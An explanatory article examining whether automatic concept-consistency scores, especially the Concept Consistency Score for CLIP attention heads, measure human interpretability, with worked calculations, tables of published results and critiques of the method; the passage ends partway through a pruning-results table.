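# Do automatic concept-consistency scores measure how well people can interpret the parts of a vision model?

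## What the scores measure and what they are taken to show

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a class name, a caption or a vector of numbers that other software can search. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the millions of internal weights, and nobody labels the intermediate steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those steps do. In much of this work, a researcher picks one component of the network, finds out what it responds to, and gives it a short description such as "dogs" or "street scenes".

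Some components allow such a description, but many do not. To tell them apart without recruiting participants, researchers compute consistency scores, which measure how far the images or phrases that go with a component share a single concept. Researchers often take a high score as a sign that people can interpret the component, even though no people took part in the calculation.

### Neurons, latents and attention heads

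The simplest component is a neuron, which combines numbers from the layer below into one number, its activation. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the comparable component is a channel. A channel consists of one filter's responses at every position, which researchers usually average to get one number per image.

When a neuron's response to each image is a single number, a researcher can investigate what it responds to by running a fixed collection of images, the probe set, through the model and sorting them by activation. The images with the highest activations are called the top-activating images. If they all show dogs' faces, "dog faces" is a sensible first guess, but that guess depends on the probe set. If the set contains no violins, a neuron that responds to violins will look like a neuron for something else.

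The top images often do not share a single concept. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of both cars and cats. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

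The sparse autoencoder is a response to this sharing. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. A latent's activation on an image is again a single number, so images can be sorted by it in the same way. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) therefore group neurons, channels and latents together as units, defining a unit as any part of the network whose response to an input is a single number. They explicitly exclude attention heads.

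Attention heads matter here because of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and text to vectors in the same space. For each batch of captioned images, training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. After training, one can measure how well a phrase fits a picture by comparing their vectors. To classify a photograph, one encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each candidate class and picks the class whose sentence vector is closest to the photograph's.

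The image encoder in the CLIP versions relevant to head scores is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds an extra vector to hold a summary, and passes them all through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the patches, transforms it, and adds the result to the summary. Because the results are added, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could write CLIP's final image vector as a sum with a separate term for every head. Most of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers, and replacing the terms from all the earlier attention layers with their averages barely changed classification accuracy. In the larger of the common CLIP models, those four layers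 have 64 heads.

For each image, a head's term is a vector with hundreds of coordinates, so finding the top images requires choosing a way to rank vectors. Suppose the term had only two coordinates, and three photographs gave (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2.5, 2.5). The first photograph ranks highest by the first coordinate, the second by the second coordinate, and the third by vector length, which is about 3.5. In general, one picks a direction *u* and computes the product *u* · *c*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the head's term for image *x*. This gives a single number per image, which depends on both the head and the chosen direction.

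Because a head's output lies in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, the direction can come from a phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm to choose, from a large pool, the phrases along which a head's output varies most from image to image. For one head, it returned phrases about a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and they concluded that the head specialises in shapes. These phrases are the head's text descriptions. Another method, which doesn't use directions, takes one picture and finds the others for which the head's output is most similar. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, did this with a picture of pandas. One head retrieved images with similar colours and another retrieved images of animals. Both methods are reasonable, but they may not give the same description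 of a given head.

### Why researchers want a score that needs no people

Testing people is slow and expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, covering 767 units in nine models. It estimates that the same test on all of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014 with roughly 7,000 units, would take over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000, or about $3.60 a unit. Automatic scoring can cover far more units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) applies an automatic score to more than 70 million units in 835 models. At $3.60 a unit, testing that many with people would cost some $250 million.

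The argument from cost is much weaker for CLIP's heads. The six CLIP models that Madasu and colleagues examined have about 320 heads in total in their last four layers, so testing them all at $3.60 each would cost little more than a thousand dollars. A human test for heads would first have to be designed, though, since a head has no ready-made top images.

Zimmermann and colleagues give a second motive in the 2024 paper. They argue that researchers can optimise whatever they can measure at scale, so a score that is easy to compute would let developers train networks to be more interpretable. This also makes a flawed score more harmful, because a network trained to raise it will score higher but may not become any easier to understand.

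### Four properties that share one word

Papers use "interpretable" for at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

Consistency is agreement among the materials that go with a component. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) lists a CLIP head whose five text descriptions are about playful siblings, a young person, three people, a woman and a man. The paper's Concept Consistency Score counts how many of a head's five descriptions fit its concept label. All five fit this head's label, "People", so it gets the top score. Another head, labelled "Professions", gets the lowest score, with descriptions about Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg. Both scores can be worked out from the labels and descriptions alone, without looking at any images.

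A description is correct if it covers the inputs that activate the component and excludes those that do not. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only for the first three. "Animal" fits all three of these top images, but it is wrong because it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" is wrong because it misses the cat. Only "pet" matches. A standard measure of the match divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and show the concept by the number that do at least one of the two. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Someone who inspects only the top images cannot tell "pet" from "animal", however consistent those images are.

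Causal importance is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the component. Gandelsman and colleagues removed heads that they had linked to a misleading cue in a set of bird photographs, and accuracy on the group of pictures that CLIP handled worst rose from 48% to 73%, so those heads clearly influenced the output. Removing them would have had the same effect even if nobody could say what they responded to, though the researchers would have needed another way to find them. A neuron could also be easy to interpret but have no causal importance, for example if it fired for every stop sign but removing it changed nothing because a dozen others did the same job.

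Human interpretability is the only one of the four that requires people by definition. Klindt and colleagues call interpretability "intimately tied to human judgment" and therefore treat it as something to establish by experiment. In a simple case, someone looks at the images that most activate a neuron, then at two new photographs, and correctly says which of the two will activate it more.

That case involves one of three working senses of the term. In the first, people can predict the component's response. Zimmermann and colleagues use this sense in the 2023 study, where a unit's score is the share of correct choices people make between two new images, and random guessing would score about one half. In the second, several people working separately give the same material the same label or near synonyms. In the third, people rate the component as clear, for example on a scale from one to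 five.

A component can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. Consider again the neuron for cars and cats. A person who has seen its top images can probably predict that a new photograph of a car will activate it and a photograph of a lake will not. Asked to name it, some people will answer "cars", some "cats", and some will give up, and most would presumably rate it as unclear. A neuron for some fine texture might do well on prediction and badly on naming because people lack a word for the texture. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. People may also rate a component as clear when they are wrong about it.

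Prediction has an advantage over agreement and clarity because it can be checked against the network's actual activation, while the other two can be judged only from the raters' responses. A study that reports a link with "human interpretability" should therefore specify which sense it measured.

### Reliability, validity and the inference at issue

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other raters, judges or samples. Human scores, like any others, have limited reliability. In the data that Zimmermann and colleagues used to check their automatic score, each unit's human score is an average over about 30 people, and a different 30 would have produced a somewhat different average. They estimated by simulation that this noise alone would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82 with the human scores.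 An automatic score's correlation with these human scores should therefore be judged against that maximum rather than against 1.

Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. If several judges agree every time that five phrases fit the label "People", their judgment is reliable and is good evidence that the phrases share a theme. Their agreement is not evidence of whether a person can predict what the head will do with a new photograph, which is a different interpretation of the score.

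The inference at issue is that people can interpret a component because it scores as consistent. Madasu and colleagues make this inference openly in their 2024 paper, where they call the bigger models "more interpretable" because more of their heads keep to one property. The paper reports no test of whether people understand those heads better. Their 2025 paper presents the Concept Consistency Score as an interpretability metric. Scores built on images can prompt the same inference, though some come with human evidence. *FaCT* (2025) proposes a score that compares the image regions behind a concept across pictures, and reports that it correlates with how interpretable users find the concepts. Similar scores are used for language models. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the language model GPT-4o reads the text passages that activate a latent most strongly and grades the latent against a rubric, and the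 average over 100 latents is called the "interpretability score". The human check in that paper compares GPT-4o's annotations with those of human annotators.

A high consistency score shows that people can interpret a CLIP head only if three conditions hold. The phrases must fairly summarize the head's output, including the part that no phrase in the pool captures. The label must separate images that activate the head from images that do not, as "pet" does and "animal" does not. And a person who reads the label or the phrases must form correct expectations about new images. A consistency score gives no direct evidence of any of these conditions, although it may correlate with all of them.

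Findings about model size show why this cannot be taken for granted. Madasu and colleagues concluded from the labels and phrases of attention heads that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret than smaller ones. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the responses of units in nine vision models, including two CLIP models, and found no benefit from a larger model or more training data. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the first concerns attention heads and the second concerns neurons and channels, mostly in different networks. But a reader who assumed that "interpretable" means the same thing in both papers would get conflicting answers about whether larger models are easier to interpret.

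## Scoring an attention head from its text descriptions

Researchers who say that one CLIP model's attention heads are easier to interpret than another's usually base this on a count of phrases. The most developed version of this count is the Concept Consistency Score (CCS), which Madasu and colleagues presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. An algorithm called TEXTSPAN picks five phrases as a head's text descriptions, ChatGPT infers a concept label from them, and three other language models judge whether each phrase fits the label. The score, from 0 to 5, is the number of phrases that all three accept.

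### How TEXTSPAN picks the phrases

TEXTSPAN is the algorithm with which Gandelsman and colleagues found the phrases for their shape head. In the larger of the common CLIP models, a head's output is a vector of 768 numbers, and the aim is to find a small set of phrases whose directions account for as much of its variation as possible. If *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ are the head's outputs for *n* images and *c̄* is their average, the variance that a set of phrases *T* explains is

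V(*T*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ ‖Proj_*T*(*c*ₖ − *c̄*)‖²

where Proj_*T* keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the phrases' directions. No formula gives the best set outright, so the algorithm builds a good one phrase by phrase:

1. Record the head's output for every image. Encode every phrase in a large pool with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each phrase's vector that lies in the space the head's outputs occupy.
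2. For each phrase vector *r*, compute the product *r* · *c*ₖ for every image, and then the variance of those products.
3. Add the phrase with the largest variance to the list.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every output, replacing *c* with *c* − (*c* · *r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*, and do the same to every phrase vector.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is long enough.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a head's output has only two coordinates, and four images give (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three phrases: "a dog" with direction (1, 0), "a puppy" with (0.8, 0.6) and "a beach" with (0, 1). In the first round the variances are 4.5 for "a dog", 3.06 for "a puppy" and 0.5 for "a beach", so "a dog" is chosen. After the subtraction, the outputs for the first two images are (0, 0), and the vector for "a puppy" is (0, 0.6). The variance for "a puppy" is now 0.18, while "a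 beach" still has 0.5. The second phrase chosen is therefore "a beach", even though "a puppy" had a much higher variance in the first round.

The phrases on a TEXTSPAN list differ by design, since each one describes variation that the earlier ones missed. Some heads still produce a list with an obvious theme. One head that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Letters" has phrases for photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, presumably because each letter adds a separate direction. A head that only separated dogs from everything else could get a low score despite its very simple function, because "a dog" would use up most of its variation in the first round and the other four phrases would describe whatever small differences remained.

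### The pool and the cut-off at five

TEXTSPAN can only return phrases from its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built theirs by asking ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of photographs, each covering a single characteristic. After looking at the results, they asked for more phrases of the kinds they had found, such as colours and letters, which brought the total to 3,498. The garbled phrase "Intrica wood carvingte" appears in both their phrase lists and those of Madasu and colleagues, so the CCS probably uses the same pool or an extension of it.

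A head can score 5 only if the pool has enough phrases about its subject. This pool has many phrases about letters and colours because the researchers asked for them, and the published lists include many phrases naming the place where a photo was taken. In OpenAI's large CLIP model, nine of the 16 heads with the top score are labelled "Locations". Those heads may well specialise in places, but a head specialising in a subject that the pool has few phrases about would have had less chance of scoring 5.

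Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that many heads had no single clear property and suggest three possible reasons: the head has no coherent role, the pool lacks the right descriptions, or the head has a clear role only in combination with others. A low CCS is compatible with all three.

They also tested how much of the model's behaviour the phrases capture. They replaced each head's output with its projection onto its own phrases, replaced everything outside the last four attention layers with averages, and measured how well CLIP still classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. With 60 phrases per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. At every list length they tried, the ChatGPT pool gave higher accuracy than pools of the same size made of common English words or random directions. A pool about eight times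 larger, written around the ImageNet classes, needed fewer phrases per head to reach a given accuracy but did about equally well at 60. More than one pool can therefore describe the same heads adequately, and the first five phrases from each might get different CCSs.

These results support lists of 60 phrases much more than lists of five, and the shortest list tested had ten. TEXTSPAN never revises an earlier choice, so the five phrases behind a CCS are the first five of the longer list. Each explains more variation than any later phrase would have at that step, but the score doesn't measure how much. Two heads can both score 5 even if the phrases explain most of one head's variation and only a small part of the other's. The score also gives the fifth phrase as much weight as the first, although the first usually explains far more.

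The end of the list may also be less stable than the beginning. Both research groups list phrases for head 6 in layer 21 of what appears to be the same large model. The first four phrases are identical, but the fifth is "Serene countryside sunrise" in one paper and "A leg" in the other. The difference doesn't affect this head's score, because neither phrase fits its label, "Professions". If a head's other four phrases all fit its label, a swap like this could decide whether the score is 4 or 5.

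### A label inferred from the phrases it must fit

Madasu and colleagues name a head's concept by giving ChatGPT the five phrases and asking for a label. They labelled five heads by hand, put these in the prompt as examples, and had ChatGPT label the rest.

The CCS procedure uses the same phrases to produce the label and to test it, which makes a high score easier to get than if someone had proposed the label in advance. If ChatGPT receives four phrases about animals and one about a forest, it can output "Wildlife" instead of "Animals" and perhaps cover all five. TEXTSPAN can produce longer lists, so one could infer the label from the first five phrases and test it on the next five, but the CCS procedure doesn't do this.

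However, reusing the phrases does not guarantee a high score. Across all six models, 17 of the 36 heads in the lowest group have labels like "Diverse", "Varied" or "Diversity". ChatGPT apparently chose these labels because it found no common theme in the lists, and the judges then rejected most or all of the phrases.

A low score doesn't prove that the phrases have nothing in common, because it can also come from a poor label. The CCS measures how well five phrases fit one particular label, so a head scores lower if ChatGPT overlooks a theme that a person would notice.

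### From verdicts to a score

The three judges are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. Each receives a phrase and the head's label and decides whether they match. If *T*₁ to *T*₅ are the phrases of head *h* and *C* is its label, then

CCS(*h*) = 1[*T*₁ fits *C*] + 1[*T*₂ fits *C*] + … + 1[*T*₅ fits *C*]

where each bracketed term equals 1 if all three judges accept the phrase and 0 otherwise.

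Madasu and colleagues call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low. They print the phrases of nine example heads, three from each group. The table below shows a hand scoring of one head from each group.

| | High: "Nature" (layer 23, head 5) | Moderate: "Material" (layer 23, head 0) | Low: "Body parts" (layer 10, head 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase 1 | Intertwined tree branches: fits | Intrica wood carvingte: fits | A leg: fits |
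| Phrase 2 | Flowing water bodies: fits | Nighttime illumination: does not fit | colorful procession: does not fit |
| Phrase 3 | A meadow: fits | Image with woven fabric design: fits | Contemplative monochrome portrait: does not fit |
| Phrase 4 | A smoky plume: fits, with some goodwill | Image with shattered glass reflections: fits | Graceful wings in motion: doubtful |
| Phrase 5 | Blossoming springtime blooms: fits | A photo of food: does not fit | Inviting reading nook: does not fit |
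| Score | 5 | 3 | 1, or 2 if wings count |

The moderate head is easy to score because wood, fabric and glass are materials, while night lighting and food are not. The other two heads each include a borderline phrase. A plume of smoke can come from a volcano or a factory chimney, and only volcanic smoke is nature in the usual sense. All three judges must have accepted this phrase, since the head has a 5, and a label as broad as "Nature" makes that easier. Wings are parts of a body, but the head that includes them is in the low group, so at most one of its phrases passed. If that phrase was "A leg", at least one judge rejected the wings.

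The calculation uses images only at the start, when TEXTSPAN records the head's outputs. After that, ChatGPT receives only phrases, and the judges receive only phrases and a label. Five invented phrases about trees and rivers would get the same score of 5 as the "Nature" head. The judges therefore cannot tell when TEXTSPAN has described a head badly. The paper's pruning experiments, which switch heads off and measure CLIP's accuracy, do use images, but they come after the scoring and do not change it.

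### The effect of requiring unanimity

Madasu and colleagues require all three judges to agree so that the quirks of any single model have less influence. The rule works well against wrong acceptances. If each judge independently accepts an unsuitable phrase 20% of the time, all three will accept it less than 1% of the time.

But the rule also rejects many suitable phrases. Suppose a head is perfectly consistent, with five phrases that all fit the label, and each judge independently accepts a fitting phrase 95% of the time. A phrase passes only if all three judges accept it, which happens about 86% of the time (0.95³). The head scores 5 only if all 15 verdicts are positive, which happens about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so it misses the top score more often than not. It scores 4 about 39% of the time and 3 or less about 15% of the time.

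The top score of 5 is very sensitive to the judges' accuracy. The consistent head would score 5 in 86% of cases if judges accepted fitting phrases 99% of the time, but in only 21% if they accepted them 90% of the time. The score also depends heavily on the voting rule. At 95% acceptance, the head would score 5 about 77% of the time with a single judge and about 96% of the time with a two-out-of-three majority vote.

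These figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently, which is unlikely for language models trained on similar text. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would act as one judge, and the 46% would rise to 77%. The real figure for judges of this accuracy probably lies between the two. Shared mistakes also make wrong acceptances more likely, because three models that misread a phrase in the same way will all accept it.

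Requiring unanimity therefore makes a 5 more informative than a 4, because a 5 means the head passed a strict test, while a 4 may mean that one phrase doesn't belong or only that one judge was too strict. One author also checked a sample of phrases against their labels by hand and mostly agreed with the language models, but overall agreement doesn't measure how often a fully consistent head loses a point.

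### The scores of six CLIP models

To compare whole models, Madasu and colleagues define CCS@K as the share of heads with a score of exactly *K*:

CCS@K = (number of heads with CCS(*h*) = *K*) / *H*

The paper describes *H* as the total number of attention heads in the model, but the published shares and lists of heads cover only the last four layers, and heads in earlier layers have no score. The last four layers contain 48 heads in each of the four smaller "B" models, which have 12 heads per layer, and 64 in each of the two larger "L" models.

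In the table, the number in each model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts an image into. OpenAI, DataComp and LAION refer to the collections of captioned images used for training. The shares come from the paper, and the average scores in the last column are calculated from them.

| Model and training data | Heads | CCS@0 | CCS@1 | CCS@2 | CCS@3 | CCS@4 | CCS@5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
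| B-32, OpenAI | 48 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.312 | 0.167 | 3.3 |
| B-32, DataComp | 48 | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.208 | 0.189 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 3.0 |
| B-16, OpenAI | 48 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 3.4 |
| B-16, LAION | 48 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.271 | 3.4 |
| L-14, OpenAI | 64 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.172 | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| L-14, LAION | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 3.7 |

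CCS@5 ranges from 0.167 (8 of 48 heads) to 0.328 (21 of 64), so in every model at least two thirds of the scored heads fall short of full consistency. The 130 heads that score 2 or 4, about 41% of the 320 scored heads, belong to none of the paper's three groups. Comparisons between high and low heads leave out these heads and the moderate group.

Madasu and colleagues conclude from the table that models with more capacity and richer training data tend to have more consistent heads. The top scores support this. Among the three models trained on OpenAI's data, CCS@5 is 0.167 and 0.208 for the smaller two and 0.25 for the larger one. But 17% of the larger model's heads score 0 or 1, against 8% for each of the smaller two, and its average score is the lowest of the three. So whether size goes with consistency in the OpenAI models depends on whether one counts perfect scores or takes the average.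 The larger LAION model beats its smaller counterpart on both measures. The differences are also small, since the gap between 0.208 and 0.25 amounts to fewer than three heads in a model with 64.

In their 2024 paper on the same six models, Madasu and colleagues also used TEXTSPAN phrases and ChatGPT labels, but they checked by hand whether the phrases fitted. They reported the share of heads with at least three fitting phrases. Adding the shares for scores of 3, 4 and 5 in the 2025 table gives the corresponding figure, and comparing the two gives a sense of how much the procedure matters.

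| Model and training data | At least three fitting phrases, 2024 | At least three fitting phrases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| B-32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.75 |
| B-32, DataComp | 0.145 | 0.63 |
| B-16, OpenAI | 0.354 | 0.79 |
| B-16, LAION | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| L-14, OpenAI | 0.453 | 0.66 |
| L-14, LAION | 0.562 | 0.84 |

Across all six models, the number of heads that meet this standard doubles from 118 to 237. For the small LAION model it rises from eight to 37. Requiring all three judges to agree should lower the count, so the increase must come from different phrases, broader labels, more lenient judging, or some mixture of these. The ranking of the models also changes, with the large OpenAI model falling from second in 2024 to fifth in 2025. Both papers use the same image collections and model names, so the change probably comes from the measurement rather than the heads.

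## What the published checks on the Concept Consistency Score establish

To support the CCS, Madasu and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with a person's and switched off heads with high and low scores to see how far CLIP's accuracy fell. They did not check how specific the labels are or how well the scores repeat, but their published lists of labels and their earlier scoring of the same six models make both checks possible.

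### Agreement between the judges and one author

One of the authors took 100 phrases from three of the models and decided whether each one fitted its head's label. Comparing these decisions with those of the language models gave a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of phrases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Across the six models, the published scores add up to 1,067 accepted phrases out of 1,600, or about two thirds. Two raters who each accepted two thirds of the phrases at random would agree on about 56% of them. If the sample had a similar mix of accepted and rejected phrases, a kappa of 0.82 means the author and the language models agreed on about 92% of it.

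Agreement on single phrases is good, but a head's score depends on five phrases. If the disagreements fall at random, all five verdicts would match the author's for about 66% of heads. The sample is also small, so with the 100 phrases split evenly among the three models, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2.

The agreement figures in the later version of the paper also seem inconsistent with one another. When two raters give yes-or-no answers, Spearman's correlation equals the usual version of Kendall's, and kappa cannot be higher than either. The figures in the first version of *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) follow this rule. That version used GPT-4o as the only judge and 50 phrases, and reported kappas from 0.68 to 0.76. In the later version, all three kappas are above 0.8 and all the correlations are below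 0.8. Two of the three Kendall values also match the first version to three decimals, despite twice as many phrases and three times as many judges. The later table may therefore mix old and new results, or the correlations may come from something other than single verdicts. Until someone explains the difference, the lower range of kappas from the first version is safer to quote.

The two versions publish identical score distributions for each of the six models, even though the first counts a phrase if GPT-4o accepts it and the later one only if GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all do. Adding judges under a unanimity rule can lower a head's score but cannot raise it. If the phrases and labels stayed the same, the distributions could match only if Gemini and Claude accepted all 1,067 phrases that GPT-4o had accepted. If they had rejected even 1% between them, the count would have fallen by about ten.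 It seems more likely that the later version kept the earlier table, in which case the published scores come from a single judge.

The study supports using language models in place of this author to decide whether a phrase fits a label. Even a perfect kappa would not answer the main question, because neither the author nor the judges could tell whether the phrases describe the head well. Nobody in the study looked at images or tried to predict what a head would do. Madasu and colleagues' project page for the conference version describes the same study, with one author and 100 phrases.

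### How much the labels narrow things down

A judge can only decide whether a phrase fits the given label, and some labels fit almost anything. The appendix lists the labels of all 79 heads that scored 5, and 31 of them (39%) are this broad: 13 are "Objects", 10 are "Descriptive" or "Descriptions", 5 are "Subjects" and 3 are "Visual". Every phrase in the pool describes something visual, and most mention an object or a subject, so it would be hard to find five that didn't fit these labels.

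One of the low-scoring heads shows how much a score can depend on the choice of label. The head's five phrases are about a furry animal, synthetic fabric, street scenes, a beach sunset and a white backdrop. ChatGPT labelled it "Textures", and the judges accepted at most one phrase. If ChatGPT had chosen "Descriptions", all five would probably have passed, and the head would have moved from the bottom group to the top one without any change in what it does. The labels "Diverse" and "Varied", which are common among the low-scoring heads, tell a reader about as little as "Descriptive" does. The judges apparently decided that a single phrase can be descriptive but not diverse.

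The table shows what happens to the share of top scores when one leaves out the heads with these broad labels.

| Model and training data | Heads scoring 5 | Of these, broad label | Share scoring 5 | Share without broad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-32, OpenAI | 8 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| B-32, DataComp | 11 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| B-16, OpenAI | 10 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| B-16, LAION | 13 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
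| L-14, OpenAI | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| L-14, LAION | 21 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The shares fall in every model, and most in the two B-32 models. This supports Madasu and colleagues' conclusion about size, because the two large models now lead all four smaller ones. Which labels count as broad is a matter of judgment. "Objects" could mean something definite if it distinguished a head from others that respond to colours or places. A stricter reader might also leave out "Creative", "Stylistic", "Themes", "Aesthetics" and "Settings". These labels occur among the top-scoring heads only in the B-16 models, so dropping them would widen the gap.

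A correction for breadth would estimate how easily a label fits phrases that have nothing to do with the head. The same judges could receive the label with a random sample of phrases from the pool, or with the phrases of all the other heads. If *b*(*C*) is the share of these phrases that they accept for label *C*, a simple corrected score is

CCS(*h*)/5 − *b*(*C*)

The nine example heads in the paper allow a rough illustration. Each head is compared with the 40 phrases from the other eight. By a hand count, about 11 of those phrases fit "Nature", including a donkey, a penguin, a beach sunset and an awe-inspiring sky, so the "Nature" head falls from 1 to about 0.7. None of the 40 fits "Letters", so a head with that label and three fitting phrases keeps its 0.6. The difference between the two, which was two points on the original scale, nearly disappears. A head labelled "Visual" with five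 fitting phrases would drop from 1 to 0, or close to it.

Dividing the result by 1 − *b*(*C*), as the formula for kappa does, would defeat the purpose, because every head with five fitting phrases would score 1 again. The simple difference also partly corrects for an uneven pool. If a fifth of the pool's phrases name places, a label such as "Locations" will fit a fifth of random phrases, and the correction subtracts that fifth from the score.

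In the 2024 paper, Madasu and colleagues did measure how far labels separate heads from each other. Their entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share the same label, and it ranged from 0.34 in the large LAION model to 0.54 in the smaller one. The score doesn't measure how broad a label is, because nine heads can share the fairly narrow label "Locations" and a single head can be the only one with the broad label "Visual".

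### Whether the scores repeat

The 2024 paper's association score, the share of heads with at least three fitting phrases, was far lower for every model than the matching share from the CCS. That would matter little if the models kept their order. To test this, one can rank the models from 1 to 6 on each measure and compare the ranks. The differences are 0 for the large LAION model, 3 for the large OpenAI model, 1 and 2 for the two small OpenAI models, 2 for the small LAION model and 0 for the DataComp model. Their squares add up to 18, which gives a Spearman correlation of

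1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.49

With only six models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 18% of the time. The two measures agree on which model comes first and which comes last, but they give little support for any finer ranking.

The labels and phrases may have changed between the two papers, in addition to the switch from hand-checking to language models. ChatGPT's underlying model changes over time, and the five worked examples in the prompt may have differed. Running TEXTSPAN again with different images or a different pool could also have produced different phrases.

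More lenient judging alone can't easily explain the doubling. In the 2025 study, an author's decisions agreed closely with the language models'. If the author had applied a much stricter standard, as the 2024 figures would require, agreement would have been poor. So either the human standard became looser too, or the phrases and labels changed.

There is some direct evidence that labels changed. Seven of the heads that the 2024 paper describes by name also have a label in the 2025 appendix. Four kept essentially the same label (two location heads, a colour head and a style head), and three have different ones. In the B-16 model trained on OpenAI's data, the "animals" head became "Subjects" and scored 5, while an "environment" head became "Effects" and scored 3. In the B-16 model trained on LAION's data, an "environment/weather" head became "Settings". "Subjects" covers much more than "animals"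 does, and similar changes in many heads could raise the scores considerably. But the researchers picked these seven heads as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such changes were.

The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about some heads. It prints the phrases of nine example heads, and three of these heads match none of the six models' lists. One of the three is a top-scoring "Animals" head, number 10 in layer 22. In the appendix, the head at that position is a "Colors" head in the large LAION model, and in the large OpenAI model it belongs to none of the three groups, so it must have scored 2 or 4. Another is a "Locations" head with a score of 3, but the appendix lists a head at the same position with the same label and a score of 5. These mismatches could be clerical errors, or separate runs of the procedure could have given different results. The paper reports no repeat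 runs of the scoring that would show which explanation is right.

Different researchers give some heads the same description. Gandelsman and colleagues had identified a shape head and a colour head in layer 22 of what appears to be the large LAION model. The CCS procedure later labelled the same two heads "Shapes" and "Colors" and gave each a score of 5. Heads with a simple visual theme may well keep their scores whoever labels them, while the scores of less obvious heads may vary with the labeller.

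### Switching heads off

The most extensive evidence in the paper comes from pruning. Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of some heads to zero, so that these heads added nothing to the image vector, and measured how well CLIP still classified images. In each model they did this once for all heads that scored 5 and once for all heads that scored 0 or 1. The seven test collections cover everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), dishes (Food-101), the country where a photograph was taken (Country-211), cat and dog breeds (Oxford-pets), photographs that are unusually hard to classify (ImageNet-A), and drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R).

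The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points, calculated from the published figures. The first number in each cell is the loss from removing the high-scoring heads, and the second is the loss from removing the low-scoring ones. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| | B-32, OpenAI | B-32, DataComp | B-16, OpenAI | B-16, LAION | L-14, OpenAI | L-14, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 8 / 4 | 11 / 8 | 10 / 4 | 13 / 6 | 16 / 11 | 21 / 3 |
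| CIFAR-10 | 4.37 / 2.07 | 1.57 / 1.64 | 14.17 / 1.66 | 3.91 / 7.44 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 1.81 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.01 / 2.69 | 1.81 / 1.23 | 16.52 / 2.84 | 11.37 / 4.41 | 2.62 / 0.73 | 3.30 / 0.12 |
| Food-101 | 10.59 / 1.89 | 3.53 / 0.89 | 12.38 / 1.37 | 19.09 / 5.23 | 2.32 / 0.28 | 4.57 / 0.67 |
| Country-211 | 5.70 / 0.86 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 12.09 / 1.02 | 12.96 / 3.58 | 8.70 / 1.28 | 10.03 / 0.75 |
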